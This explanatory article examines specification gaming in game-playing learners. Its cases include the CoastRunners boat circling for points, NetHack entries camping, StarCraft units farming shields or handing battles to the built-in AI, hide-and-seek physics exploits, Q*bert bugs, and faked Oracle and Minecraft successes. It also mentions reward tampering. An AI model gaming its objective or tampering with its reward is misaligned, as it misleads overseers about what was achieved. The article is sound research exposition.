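# Specification gaming in games with exact win conditions, and what it shows about robust skill

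## How a program learns from the result of a game

Specification gaming occurs when a learning program scores well on its objective as written, but in a way that the people who wrote the objective did not intend. Many of the known examples come from video games and board games, although games should leave little room for it because their rules determine who has won and a computer can check the result. Programs that learn from such results have beaten the best human players. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1, when specialists had thought that level of play was at least ten years away, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). But other programs have collected points instead of finishing a race, or have won through faults in the game software, and Go programs stronger than any human have lost to opponents that an amateur can beat.

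### Policy, reward and return

These programs learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a number, and adjusts its behaviour so that the number tends to be larger next time. In the field's vocabulary, as Plaat applies it to board games, a position is a state and a move is an action. The policy is the program's rule for choosing a move in each position, and it may either pick one move or give every legal move a probability. The reward is the number the program receives after a move. In a game like chess, the reward is usually +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any move before the end.

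The return is the sum of the rewards in one game. Some systems shrink later rewards with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with a factor of 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Plaat sets the factor to 1 for chess and Go, so a win on move 200 counts as much as a win on move 20.

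Training aims at the largest possible average return, which *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the expected total reward. For a policy π and a game of T moves,

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r₁ is the reward after the first move, r₂ the reward after the second and so on, and E stands for the average over games. If the only reward comes at the end, and is +1, 0 or −1, this reduces to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A program that wins 60 games in a hundred, draws 30 and loses 10 has a J of 0.5.

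The average covers only the games that occur when this policy plays. *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this explicit by drawing every sequence of moves from π. A position that never arises adds nothing to J, however badly the program would handle it. The opponent matters just as much, since it chooses half the moves, and the same policy can have a high J against one opponent and a low J against another. When a program plays a copy of itself, J averaged over both sides is exactly zero at every level of skill, because each win for one copy is a loss for the other. Developers therefore have to measure strength in matches against a different opponent.

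### The result, the score and the shaping reward

The reward in the formula doesn't have to be the result of the game. The developer chooses which number to use, and three candidates are easy to confuse.

The win condition is the rule that decides who has won, such as checkmate in chess. The in-game score is a tally that many video games keep during play, and it may be only loosely connected to winning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions both winning at chess, for a score of +1, and getting a high score in an Atari video game as goals for the same kind of learner. Grouping them is mathematically correct, but the +1 in chess represents the win itself, while an Atari score counts whatever the game's makers chose.

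A shaping reward is an extra reward for intermediate steps, which developers add because the final result alone comes too rarely for the program to learn from. Murphy calls this problem sparse reward, because almost every action earns 0 and the program seldom gets any feedback. The risk is that the program learns to collect the bonus instead of winning. In Murphy's example, a football-playing program that gets a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it and let go over and over. Developers can avoid this by making each bonus equal to the change in some fixed rating of the situation. The program then loses on leaving a better-rated situation whatever it gained by entering it, so going back and forth earns nothing.

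In several famous cases of specification gaming in games, the reward was points, so these cases don't show what happens when a program learns from victory. In the racing game CoastRunners, for example, a boat circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the original account, describes the points as the game's own score, while *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls them a shaping reward. Both labels fit, because the points were part of the game and the developers relied on them to guide the boat towards the finish.

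### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a much cleaner case of learning from the result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go but no human games to study, and trained a separate copy for each game (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns in much the same way, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023).

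The core of the program is a neural network, a formula with very many adjustable parameters. It takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each move. The value output is a number v that predicts how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Many writers call these outputs the policy network and the value network.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves that the search has rarely tried, that the policy network rates as likely, and that have led to good values so far. When the pass reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the new value into every position along the path. AlphaZero made 800 passes per move during training. Go programmers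 call the number of positions examined before a move "visits". More visits make ordinary play stronger, and a program "without search" plays directly from its policy network.

When the search ends, the program counts how often the search went through each candidate move. In a match it plays the move with the highest count, while in training it picks a move at random in proportion to the counts. During training, the developers also add noise to the network's move probabilities so that the program tries moves it would otherwise neglect.

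Training games come from self-play, with the program choosing the moves for both sides. When a game is over the rules give the outcome z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Each position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets. The value network should have predicted z, and the policy network should have spread its probabilities the way the search spread its visits. Silver and colleagues put both into one error, which training makes as small as it can:

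loss = (z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here p(a) is the probability that the policy network gave to move a, q(a) is the probability that the search gave it, and the sum runs over all moves. The last term, with a small constant c, discourages very large values of the network's parameters θ. The adjusted network plays the next games. The search normally picks better moves than the network would alone, so training the network to match the search improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

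AlphaZero's chess training took 44 million games and nine hours on about 5,000 specialised processors. It then lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016. In Go, after 21 million training games and 34 hours, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

The true result enters this loop only as z at the end of each game and inside the search when a line of play reaches the end. Everywhere else the program relies on the network's estimate of who is winning. Silver and colleagues concede that such a network may introduce spurious errors, but they argue that these tend to cancel because the search averages over many evaluations. That should work when the errors point in different directions. If the network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same way, averaging does not remove the error. Extra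 visits may not uncover it either, because the search makes few visits to moves that the network rates as poor.

### Specification gaming and robustness failure

Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a pupil copying homework to get good marks without learning the material. Suppose a developer gives a chess program one point for every check because checks can lead to mate. The program learns to earn a high reward by checking the enemy king for as long as it can, but it never mates it.

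In a robustness failure, the program fails by its own measure of success. Suppose a second chess program receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and all its training opponents move their king to the corner early on. It beats all of them. Then it meets a player who leaves the king in the centre. The program gives up its queen to attack the empty corner, and loses. The reward for that game is −1, as the developer intended.

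In any odd case, developers can check the reward that the program actually received. If the reward was high but they are unhappy with the behavior, that points to gaming, while a low reward points to a robustness failure. Surprise is a poor guide to whether a program is gaming its specification. Krakovna and colleagues credit the same inventiveness with Move 37, the unconventional move that helped AlphaGo win its second game against Lee Sedol, and they admit that they have no objective way to separate welcome novelties from unwelcome ones. They also count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. By that broad definition, the developer of the second chess program misspecified the task by picking the wrong opponents, which makes the two kinds of failure harder to distinguish.

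### The claim under test

The claim is that a program that learns from exact information about whether it won must become robustly skilled. Two good arguments support it. First, no human judge decides the reward, so the program can't earn it by fooling one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the people grading it believed it had grasped the object. A program can't fake a checkmate this way. Second, the reward doesn't depend on a substitute measure that could diverge from what people want. OpenAI attributes failures like the boat's to "imperfect but easily measured proxies", but winning isn't a proxy if the developer wants the program to win.

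Self-play is another reason to expect robust skill, since the program always faces an opponent of its own strength that benefits from every mistake. Wang and colleagues, who go on to report evidence against this expectation, write that such adversarial training might lead to robustness by itself, and that self-play will tend to have found the exploits that are easy to discover. Idealised versions of self-play have even been proved to converge on a policy that no opponent can exploit.

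J is an average, but robustness concerns the worst case. Suppose one kind of position turns up in one training game in a million, and the program always loses it. Learning to win there would raise J by only two millionths, yet an opponent who could steer every game into such a position would win every game. In AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess, it would have come up about 44 times.

The claim therefore needs more than an exact win condition. It needs five things to hold, and each of them can fail.

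1. The reward has to be the result. If the developer feeds in points or bonuses, the program learns to collect points or bonuses, and whether it also learns to win depends on how the two happen to line up.

2. The game program has to be the game. A learner plays against a piece of software and has no access to the rulebook behind it, so a fault in the software can become a way to win. Even sound software contains decisions that somebody had to make. Silver and colleagues scored overlong chess games as draws, and they cut off overlong Go games and scored them by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a rule set for computer Go.

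3. The player has to stay inside the game. The result sits in a computer's memory like any other data, and a program that can reach it could change the record and skip the playing. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering, and note that a program in a sealed-off simulator cannot do it.

4. Training has to cover enough situations. A program that always meets the same levels of a video game may do well on those and badly on new ones. Murphy describes games that generate a fresh level at random for every attempt, which forces the learner to generalise instead of fitting itself to one environment.

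5. Training has to cover enough opponents. In self-play a program meets only itself and its earlier versions, and beating them says little about its exploitability, meaning how much an opponent who had prepared for this one program could gain against it.

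## When the reward is the score and not the result

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published OpenAI's account of the circling boat in CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained a program to maximize the score.

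The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after being knocked over. It steered in a large circle, timing each pass to reach the targets just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but on average the program scored about 20 percent more than human players.

Clark and Amodei also report that circling earned more points than a boat can get by completing the course in the normal way. This matters more than the comparison with humans, because if finishing had been worth more, the circling might only have been a bad habit that further training would remove. Instead, the program had found a better solution to the problem it was given, and a stronger learner would have been even less likely to head for the finish. The software was also working as intended, since the targets were meant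 to reappear, whereas the program that ran up points in the arcade game Q*bert did so through a bug.

OpenAI ran CoastRunners in its own Universe software, although Dharna and colleagues place it among the Atari games of a standard research collection. According to the release post, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), programs in Universe read the screen's pixels and use a virtual keyboard and mouse.

Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. Giving points for items along a path is a reasonable way to get a program to follow the path, unless the items reappear after they are collected. So developers have to judge a reward by looking at the whole game, not just the reward's definition.

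### Why developers use the score at all

In some games, a program rewarded only for winning gets that reward so rarely that it has nothing to learn from. In NetHack, first released in 1987, the player must go down through about 50 levels of a randomly generated dungeon, fetch an amulet and bring it back to the surface, which players call ascending. Death is final, and the next attempt starts in a new dungeon. In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report that winning games last hundreds of thousands of steps. They knew of no program that had ascended in the version they used.

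A computer can easily detect an ascension in NetHack. But if the reward is 1 for ascending and 0 otherwise, a beginner agent gets 0 in every game, whether it dies on the first level or the tenth. Every policy it tries has the same average return, so training can't favor one over another. Self-play in chess or Go largely avoids this problem because one of two equally bad players usually wins, but NetHack is a single-player game.

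Developers therefore train on the in-game score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. Among people who win, the score is a fair sign of success. Hambro and colleagues found an average score of 6.98 million in a sample of 20,000 human ascensions. But 12,200 points is enough to ascend, and some experts try to do it with as few as possible.

The 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, was open to both learning programs and hand-written ones. The organisers ranked entries first by ascensions (wins), then by median score, then by mean score. No entry got close to ascending, so in practice the median score decided the order. The organisers also rotated the starting character, and a median depends heavily on how the weak characters do. Some entries protected them by staying on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters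 are less dangerous. Some stopped playing after passing a certain score to save time, and the best neural-network entry ended 46 percent of its games by quitting. Hambro and colleagues write that many teams raised their scores "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon". Many characters that stayed near the surface starved, because a character that doesn't explore runs out of food. The winning median was 5,300, only just above what the organisers consider a beginner's score.

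Dharna and colleagues describe these entries as agents that learned to camp on early levels and kill monsters over and over, but the top three entries overall were hand-written programs. The best neural-network entry, RAPH, was a hybrid in which a network learned how to fight and hand-written rules handled exploration. RAPH did mostly stay on the first level, but its programmers probably made that decision. They knew that the aim of NetHack is to ascend, and they worked to raise the score that would determine their ranking.

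### Counting the same damage twice

Designers can try to get the benefits of both kinds of reward by adding a bonus for winning to the points for progress. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) does this for small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side has its own learning program, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The stated goal is to win as many battles as possible, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat. But the default reward is for damage and kills, with a bonus for victory. Samvelyan and colleagues also offered a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but encouraged everyone to use the default so that results would be comparable.

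Enemy units of a race called the Protoss have shields that an attacker must remove before it can harm the unit itself. The shield recovers if nobody hits the unit for a while. Samvelyan later told Dharna and colleagues that the programs learned to exploit this. Instead of killing a Protoss unit when they could, they let its shield recover, shot the shield away again, and repeated the cycle. He gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how many battles the programs lost this way, or whether they often won after a few extra rounds.

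The benchmark's reward formula allows this behaviour. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, explains that the programs earn the health and shield points they remove at each step. The benchmark divides these points by the enemy's total health and shields plus all possible bonuses, then multiplies by 20. A complete victory should therefore be worth 20, but the total can go higher because health and shields regenerate. Suppose the enemy's health, shields and the bonuses add up to 500. A team that simply wins gets 20, while a team that lets 100 shield points recover twice, removes them each time and then wins gets 20 × 700/500, or 28.

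### When going round beats finishing

The boat and the StarCraft teams both found a source of reward that renews itself. Whether this source is worth more than the intended goal depends on the size of the reward and on the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a boat is at the mouth of a lagoon. It can finish the race, which takes as long as one lap of the lagoon, earns 10 points and ends the game. Or it can circle for ever and earn 1 point per lap. If γ applies once per lap, the two plans are worth

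finishing: 10

looping: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Looping is worth more when 1/(1 − γ) is greater than 10, which means γ is greater than 0.9. The endless loop is worth 5 points when γ is 0.8, 20 when it is 0.95, and 100 when it is 0.99.

In practice, developers usually discount per move. If a lap takes 15 moves, a factor of 0.9 per lap corresponds to about 0.993 per move. The best plan for this boat is to finish at a factor of 0.99 per move, the value that Samvelyan and colleagues used in their StarCraft experiments, but to circle at 0.995. The game and its points are the same in both cases, so a developer who raised the factor to make the program plan further ahead would have caused the circling.

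Lowering the discount factor doesn't always fix this, though. If the finish is ten laps away instead of one, finishing is worth 10γ⁹, and looping is worth more at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Finishing does best relative to looping at γ = 0.9, where it is worth 3.9 points against 10. A lower factor reduces the value of looping, but it also reduces the value of a distant finish. Without discounting, the boat scores more by circling if it has time for more than ten laps.

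### Bonuses that cancel on a round trip

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on an older case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

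Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to bonuses that lack a particular form. Their remedy is the bonus mentioned earlier, equal to the change in a fixed rating of the situation. Φ stands for the rating, which they call the potential, and the developer is free to choose it. For a move a that leads from situation s to situation s′, the lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the bonus as

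F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The program gains the discounted rating of the place it reaches and loses the rating of the place it leaves. Over several moves nearly everything cancels. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second, one step later, takes away the same γΦ(s₁). After n moves the bonuses, discounted in the usual way, add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Only the first and last situations are left.

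Suppose each lap of the lagoon is split into two halves, with a discount factor of 0.9 per half. The developer rates the entrance 0 and the far side 4. Crossing to the far side earns 0.9 × 4 − 0, or 3.6. Coming back earns 0.9 × 0 − 4, or −4, which is discounted to −3.6 because it comes one step later. Every lap therefore adds up to zero, whereas the targets in the earlier version gave 1 point per lap.

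This also works if the entrance isn't rated 0. If the developer rates it 2, the boat loses a little on each lap, and over endless laps the bonuses add up to −2. They also add up to −2 for a boat that leaves for the finish, provided that the rating drops to 0 when the game ends. The bonuses change the value of every plan from the same starting point by the same amount, so the plan that was best without them is still best with them.

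These rewards can still speed up learning because they arrive early. Suppose the entrance is rated 0 again and a buoy on the way to the finish is rated 6. A boat that reaches the buoy gets 5.4 before it has seen the finish line. It loses the same amount, after discounting, when the race ends, but by then it has learned the way.

Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the game, any other kind of change to the rewards, apart from simple rescaling, may make a worse policy look best. In the StarCraft case, a safe bonus could use the negative of the enemy's remaining health and shields as the rating. Shooting away 50 shield points would then add roughly 50 to the reward, and letting them recover would subtract roughly 50. The benchmark rewarded the damage but subtracted nothing when the shields recovered.

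### When the score is the objective

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) states the general rule that shaping by potentials always preserves the set of optimal policies. This guarantee protects the best way to win if the underlying reward is for winning, but it also protects looping if the reward is a score that favours looping. With a factor of 0.95 per lap, the invented loop was worth 20 and the finish 10. A potential with a rating of 2 at the entrance lowers these values to 18 and 8, so the boat keeps circling.

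The remedy for CoastRunners depends on whether its points count as a shaping reward or as the game's own score. If they were a shaping reward added to the goal of finishing, as Krakovna and colleagues have it, then Ng and colleagues show how to design better bonuses. But OpenAI trained the program on the score, with no separate reward for the result of the race, so the developers would have to change the objective before potential-based bonuses could help.

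Clark and Amodei propose several ways of doing that. A program could imitate human players, most of whom try to complete the course. People could also give feedback on its games, and a very small amount might have been enough to stop the circling. Or a program could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They acknowledge that this last idea could fail, because a program that has seen many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never serious. They present these as research directions and report no tests of them on the boat.

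Ng and colleagues' result also concerns the best possible policy, which a program may never get near. In NetHack, a developer could add a potential based on depth to a reward for ascending, and ascending would remain the best policy. But the program would still have to learn how to ascend, and no entry to the NetHack Challenge came close.

### How experts get bonuses wrong

More than twenty years after Ng and colleagues published their formula, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of these, 92 percent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for a very small game.

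In this game, a figure moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes hungry again whenever it stops eating, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm and its settings, and to set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the aim exactly, and all the algorithms on offer could learn from it, but 97 percent of participants added shaping.

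Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each participant's reward values and compared it with the best policy under the exact reward, so any shortfall came from the participant's values and not from the learning. By this test, 53 percent of the designs failed to express the task. Many of the mistakes depended on the layout. The share of sound designs was 83 percent when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent when they were as far apart as possible.

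One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. This ranks the four conditions quite reasonably by how pleasant they are, but as a reward it makes standing at the water and drinking forever the best policy. The figure collects 0.3 at nearly every step there. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, and the figure has about a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it without becoming thirsty. If it becomes thirsty on the way, it has to walk back at −1 per step.

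Of the participants, 83 percent chose their numbers by ranking conditions like this. A learning program adds up the rewards over the whole game, so a mildly good condition that lasts can outweigh a very good one that is hard to reach. Only 30 percent of the participants mentioned this.

Whether a sound reward works may depend on the training settings. In separate computer experiments, Booth and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for each of the other three conditions. Programs trained with this reward averaged between about 87,000 and 102,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training when the discount factor was 0.8, but between about 5,000 and 20,000 when it was 0.99. A developer who finds such a reward by trial and error may have to start again after changing the discount factor.

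The study covers a single toy game and an hour of work, so its percentages can't be applied to professional teams working for months. But those teams work on games with far more than four numbers to get wrong, and knowing about the danger may not be enough to avoid it. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the program would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. The same participant's design gave 0.5 for this condition, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

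## When the game program has faults

A developer can avoid these mistakes by rewarding only wins, but a win from a fault in the game's software earns the same reward as a win from good play.

Researchers usually wrap a game in a second layer of code that passes the learner's moves to the game and returns observations and rewards. Several well-known faults are in this layer or in how it interacts with the game.

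### StarCraft units that left the battle

Researchers can also run the StarCraft II battles of Samvelyan and colleagues with rewards for the result alone, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without shaping rewards. The rewards went up, and the team assumed that the programs were learning to fight. When they watched some battles, they saw the units running out of the area in which the research software controlled them. The AI built into StarCraft II, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took back control and did the fighting.

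The reward was correct, because a battle won this way is a real victory under the rules of StarCraft. The designers had never specified that the learning programs had to win it themselves.

A rough calculation shows why training favored leaving. The built-in AI always commands the enemy, and in some battles the two armies are identical. If the same AI commanded both armies in one of these battles, each should win about half the time, for an average reward near 0. A team of beginners that loses almost every battle averages close to −1. The units can get from −1 to 0 by leaving if they just learn to walk in one direction, whereas getting there by fighting requires several separate programs to learn to shoot at the same enemy and to stop once they have dealt enough damage to kill it.

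According to Dharna and colleagues, the developers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. They left the reward unchanged. The published benchmark restricts that AI in other ways too. An idle StarCraft unit normally returns fire without orders, so Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the learners' units with copies that don't. They also let units attack only enemies within shooting range, which makes it harder to use the game's own command for advancing on a distant enemy and attacking it. Their paper doesn't mention the hand-over, though. The account of it relies on Foerster's recollection, and he gives no win rates.

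### Hide-and-seek in a simulated world

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step the hiders earn +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers earn the opposite. The reward applies the rule of hide-and-seek at every step, and there is no winner or loser at the end. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Players can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. They earn nothing directly for handling objects.

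In the earliest versions of the game, the playing field had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders picked up a wall during their head start and ran backwards forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes a box instead of a wall and reports that this happened only rarely. Both accounts could be right if the hiders learned the trick in only a few training runs but the seekers could never beat it afterwards.

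The reward was correct here too, because a hider far away behind a wall is hidden. The developers fixed the problem by putting walls around the field and adding a penalty of −10 for going too far outside a square of 18 metres. If the penalty applies at every step, a hider who is out of sight beyond the limit earns 1 − 10, or −9, which is worse than the −1 for standing in full view inside. Because the walls changed the world and the penalty changed the reward, Dharna and colleagues admit that they could have filed the case under either heading.

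With the field closed, the two teams developed a long series of strategies. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and climb in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were using their preparation time to move the ramps to the edge of the field and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left.

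After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to surf. A seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp onto the box, rides the box to the shelter and jumps in. This works because the software moves a player by applying a force to its body, even when the player isn't on the ground, so a seeker that grips the box it is standing on carries the box along with it. A real person can't do this, because pulling on a box while standing on it doesn't move you or the box.

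Baker and colleagues do not describe a software fix for surfing. The hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before building the shelter. This only partly worked, and their reward kept falling after they discovered it. Baker and colleagues think that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

Other tricks exploited the way the simulator handles contact between solid objects. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the field at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. According to Packt Hub, seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at an angle that launched them into the air.

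Errors like these are common in simulated physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains one in detail. A simulator computes motion in short time steps, and in this one the steps were longer for creatures made of fewer parts. Some creatures evolved bodies so small that their lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing them up, which made the creatures vibrate along the ground instead of walking. The developers fixed the simulator by damping contact with the ground, adjusting the time step and setting a minimum body size. Baker and colleagues report no such fix for the ramps and list building environments without such behaviour as future work.

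### A move that crashed the opponents

The fault can also be in the opponent. Lehman and colleagues recount a 1997 tournament that was the final project of Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students submitted programs to play five-in-a-row, a larger relative of noughts and crosses, on an infinite board. Most of the programs searched through possible moves. One used a neural network that its author had evolved by repeatedly keeping the networks that did best and copying them with random changes.

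This network could choose squares with enormous coordinates, and it evolved to win many games by opening with an extremely distant move. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

The network was rewarded for winning, and its distant moves did win games. Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", but it is hard to say which rule they would break, since an infinite board has no edge. The moves were worthless as play, because a stone that far away can't help make five in a row. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have kept running and been a move ahead. Lehman and colleagues mention no repair. The other students would have had to make it in their own programs, since neither the rules nor the reward needed changing.

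### Checks that misread success

Sometimes developers have to write their own check for an event that the game doesn't announce. In the dungeon game NetHack, one research task is to find a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier programs often failed to reach her. In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues trained a program with extra rewards based on what a language model rated as progress in the game. Dharna and colleagues report that it succeeded in 40 percent of its games, which nobody had managed before.

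When the researchers looked at the games, they found that the program never went down to look for the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold makes the character hallucinate, and every monster on the screen then changes its appearance at random from step to step. Often enough, a monster next to the character eventually looked like the Oracle, and the check recorded a success.

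NetHack was working properly, because hallucination is supposed to make players misidentify monsters. The fault was in the check, which relied on appearance. Dharna and colleagues don't describe a repair, but the check could have used the game's internal record of who was standing there. The 40 percent looked like a breakthrough in dungeon exploration until somebody watched the games.

A similar mistake turned up when OpenAI trained a program to play Minecraft, in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, an unusable copy of the item appears in the inventory although nobody has made it. OpenAI's check counted this as obtaining the item, so the program collected the reward for a crafting table without having one, and then couldn't make the wooden pickaxe that requires it. The problem didn't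 occur, even with the same faulty check, in a version of the program that had first learned to imitate the opening minutes of human games, in which people reliably craft these items properly.

In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber replaced the whole game with a learned imitation. They trained one neural network to compress images from the shooting game Doom and another to predict what would happen next. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions, where it had to survive monsters that throw fireballs. In some games, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear.

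Nothing like this is possible in Doom. The second network had learned from recorded play, and its predictions were unreliable in situations that the recordings didn't cover, so the controller learned to seek reward in exactly those situations. The controller also had access to the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They made the predictions more random so that a controller could rely less on any particular error. Testing for this kind of fault is simple as long as the real game is available, because the trick fails when the controller plays there.

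The programmer Tom Murphy VII wrote a program that used recordings of human play to learn which numbers in a game's memory tend to go up, and then pressed buttons to raise them. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before it would have lost and left it paused.

### Nearly a million points in Q*bert

In 2018 Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter evolved networks to play Atari games, using the score as the reward. Two of them helped Lehman and colleagues write an account of what happened. Some of the networks found two bugs in Q*bert, an arcade game in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. This case combines a fault in the game with the previous section's problem of rewarding the score.

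One of the bugs was already known. The player jumps off the platforms and lures an enemy into following. Both die, and the player earns points for the enemy. For some reason the game doesn't deduct a life, so the player can repeat this until the experiment's limit of 100,000 frames. Lehman and colleagues give no separate score for this trick.

The other bug was new. If the player completes the first level in a particular sequence, the game doesn't advance to the second. Instead, the platforms blink and the player collects a huge number of points while hopping around more or less aimlessly. The game's counter resets to zero after 99,999, and it did so many times. The bug raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. People had been playing Q*bert for decades, but even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

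Lehman and colleagues don't mention any repair to the game. Whether it needs one depends on what the score is for. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if Atari games are used to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter that a program used a loophole, because it has shown that it can find reward. A million points is an excellent result by that standard, but it is little evidence of how well the program plays Q*bert.

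### What separates an exploit from a discovery

A surprising move can be good play rather than an exploit of a fault in the program. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalled in an interview that Go players thought its Move 37 was a mistake by the operator. The move was a "shoulder hit", which players learn to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. People now consider the idea reasonable and use it.

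A better test is to imagine the same game on software without faults. Move 37 would be just as good, even on a wooden board. The distant stone in five-in-a-row would achieve nothing against a person playing on paper. The blinking platforms would disappear, the hallucinating NetHack character would still be on the first level, and the StarCraft units would have to fight their own battle. In every case except Move 37, the result depended on the code, and a player who understood the game perfectly but not the code would have had no reason to try the same thing.

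Passing this test doesn't make a strategy welcome. The best-known example is Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko. In 1981 Lenat entered a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget and fights with it under printed rules. Eurisko tried out designs in simulated battles while Lenat sorted through the results. They arrived at a fleet with many slow, heavily armoured ships, quite unlike what experienced players built, and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and Eurisko won again with a new design. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournament if he kept winning, and he stopped entering.

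Eurisko's fleets obeyed the printed rules and didn't exploit a bug, so the other players could have built the same ships if they had thought of them. It's less clear how much the program contributed, since Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the 1981 win and Eurisko with about 40 percent.

Whether Eurisko gamed a specification depends on whose intentions count. The organisers hoped their rules would produce interesting battles between varied fleets, so for them the result was a failure of the rules. Lenat wanted to win, and his program helped him do so. The student with the five-in-a-row network may have felt the same way about the forfeits. The question hardly arises in StarCraft, because the people who set up the battles also wanted the programs to learn to fight.

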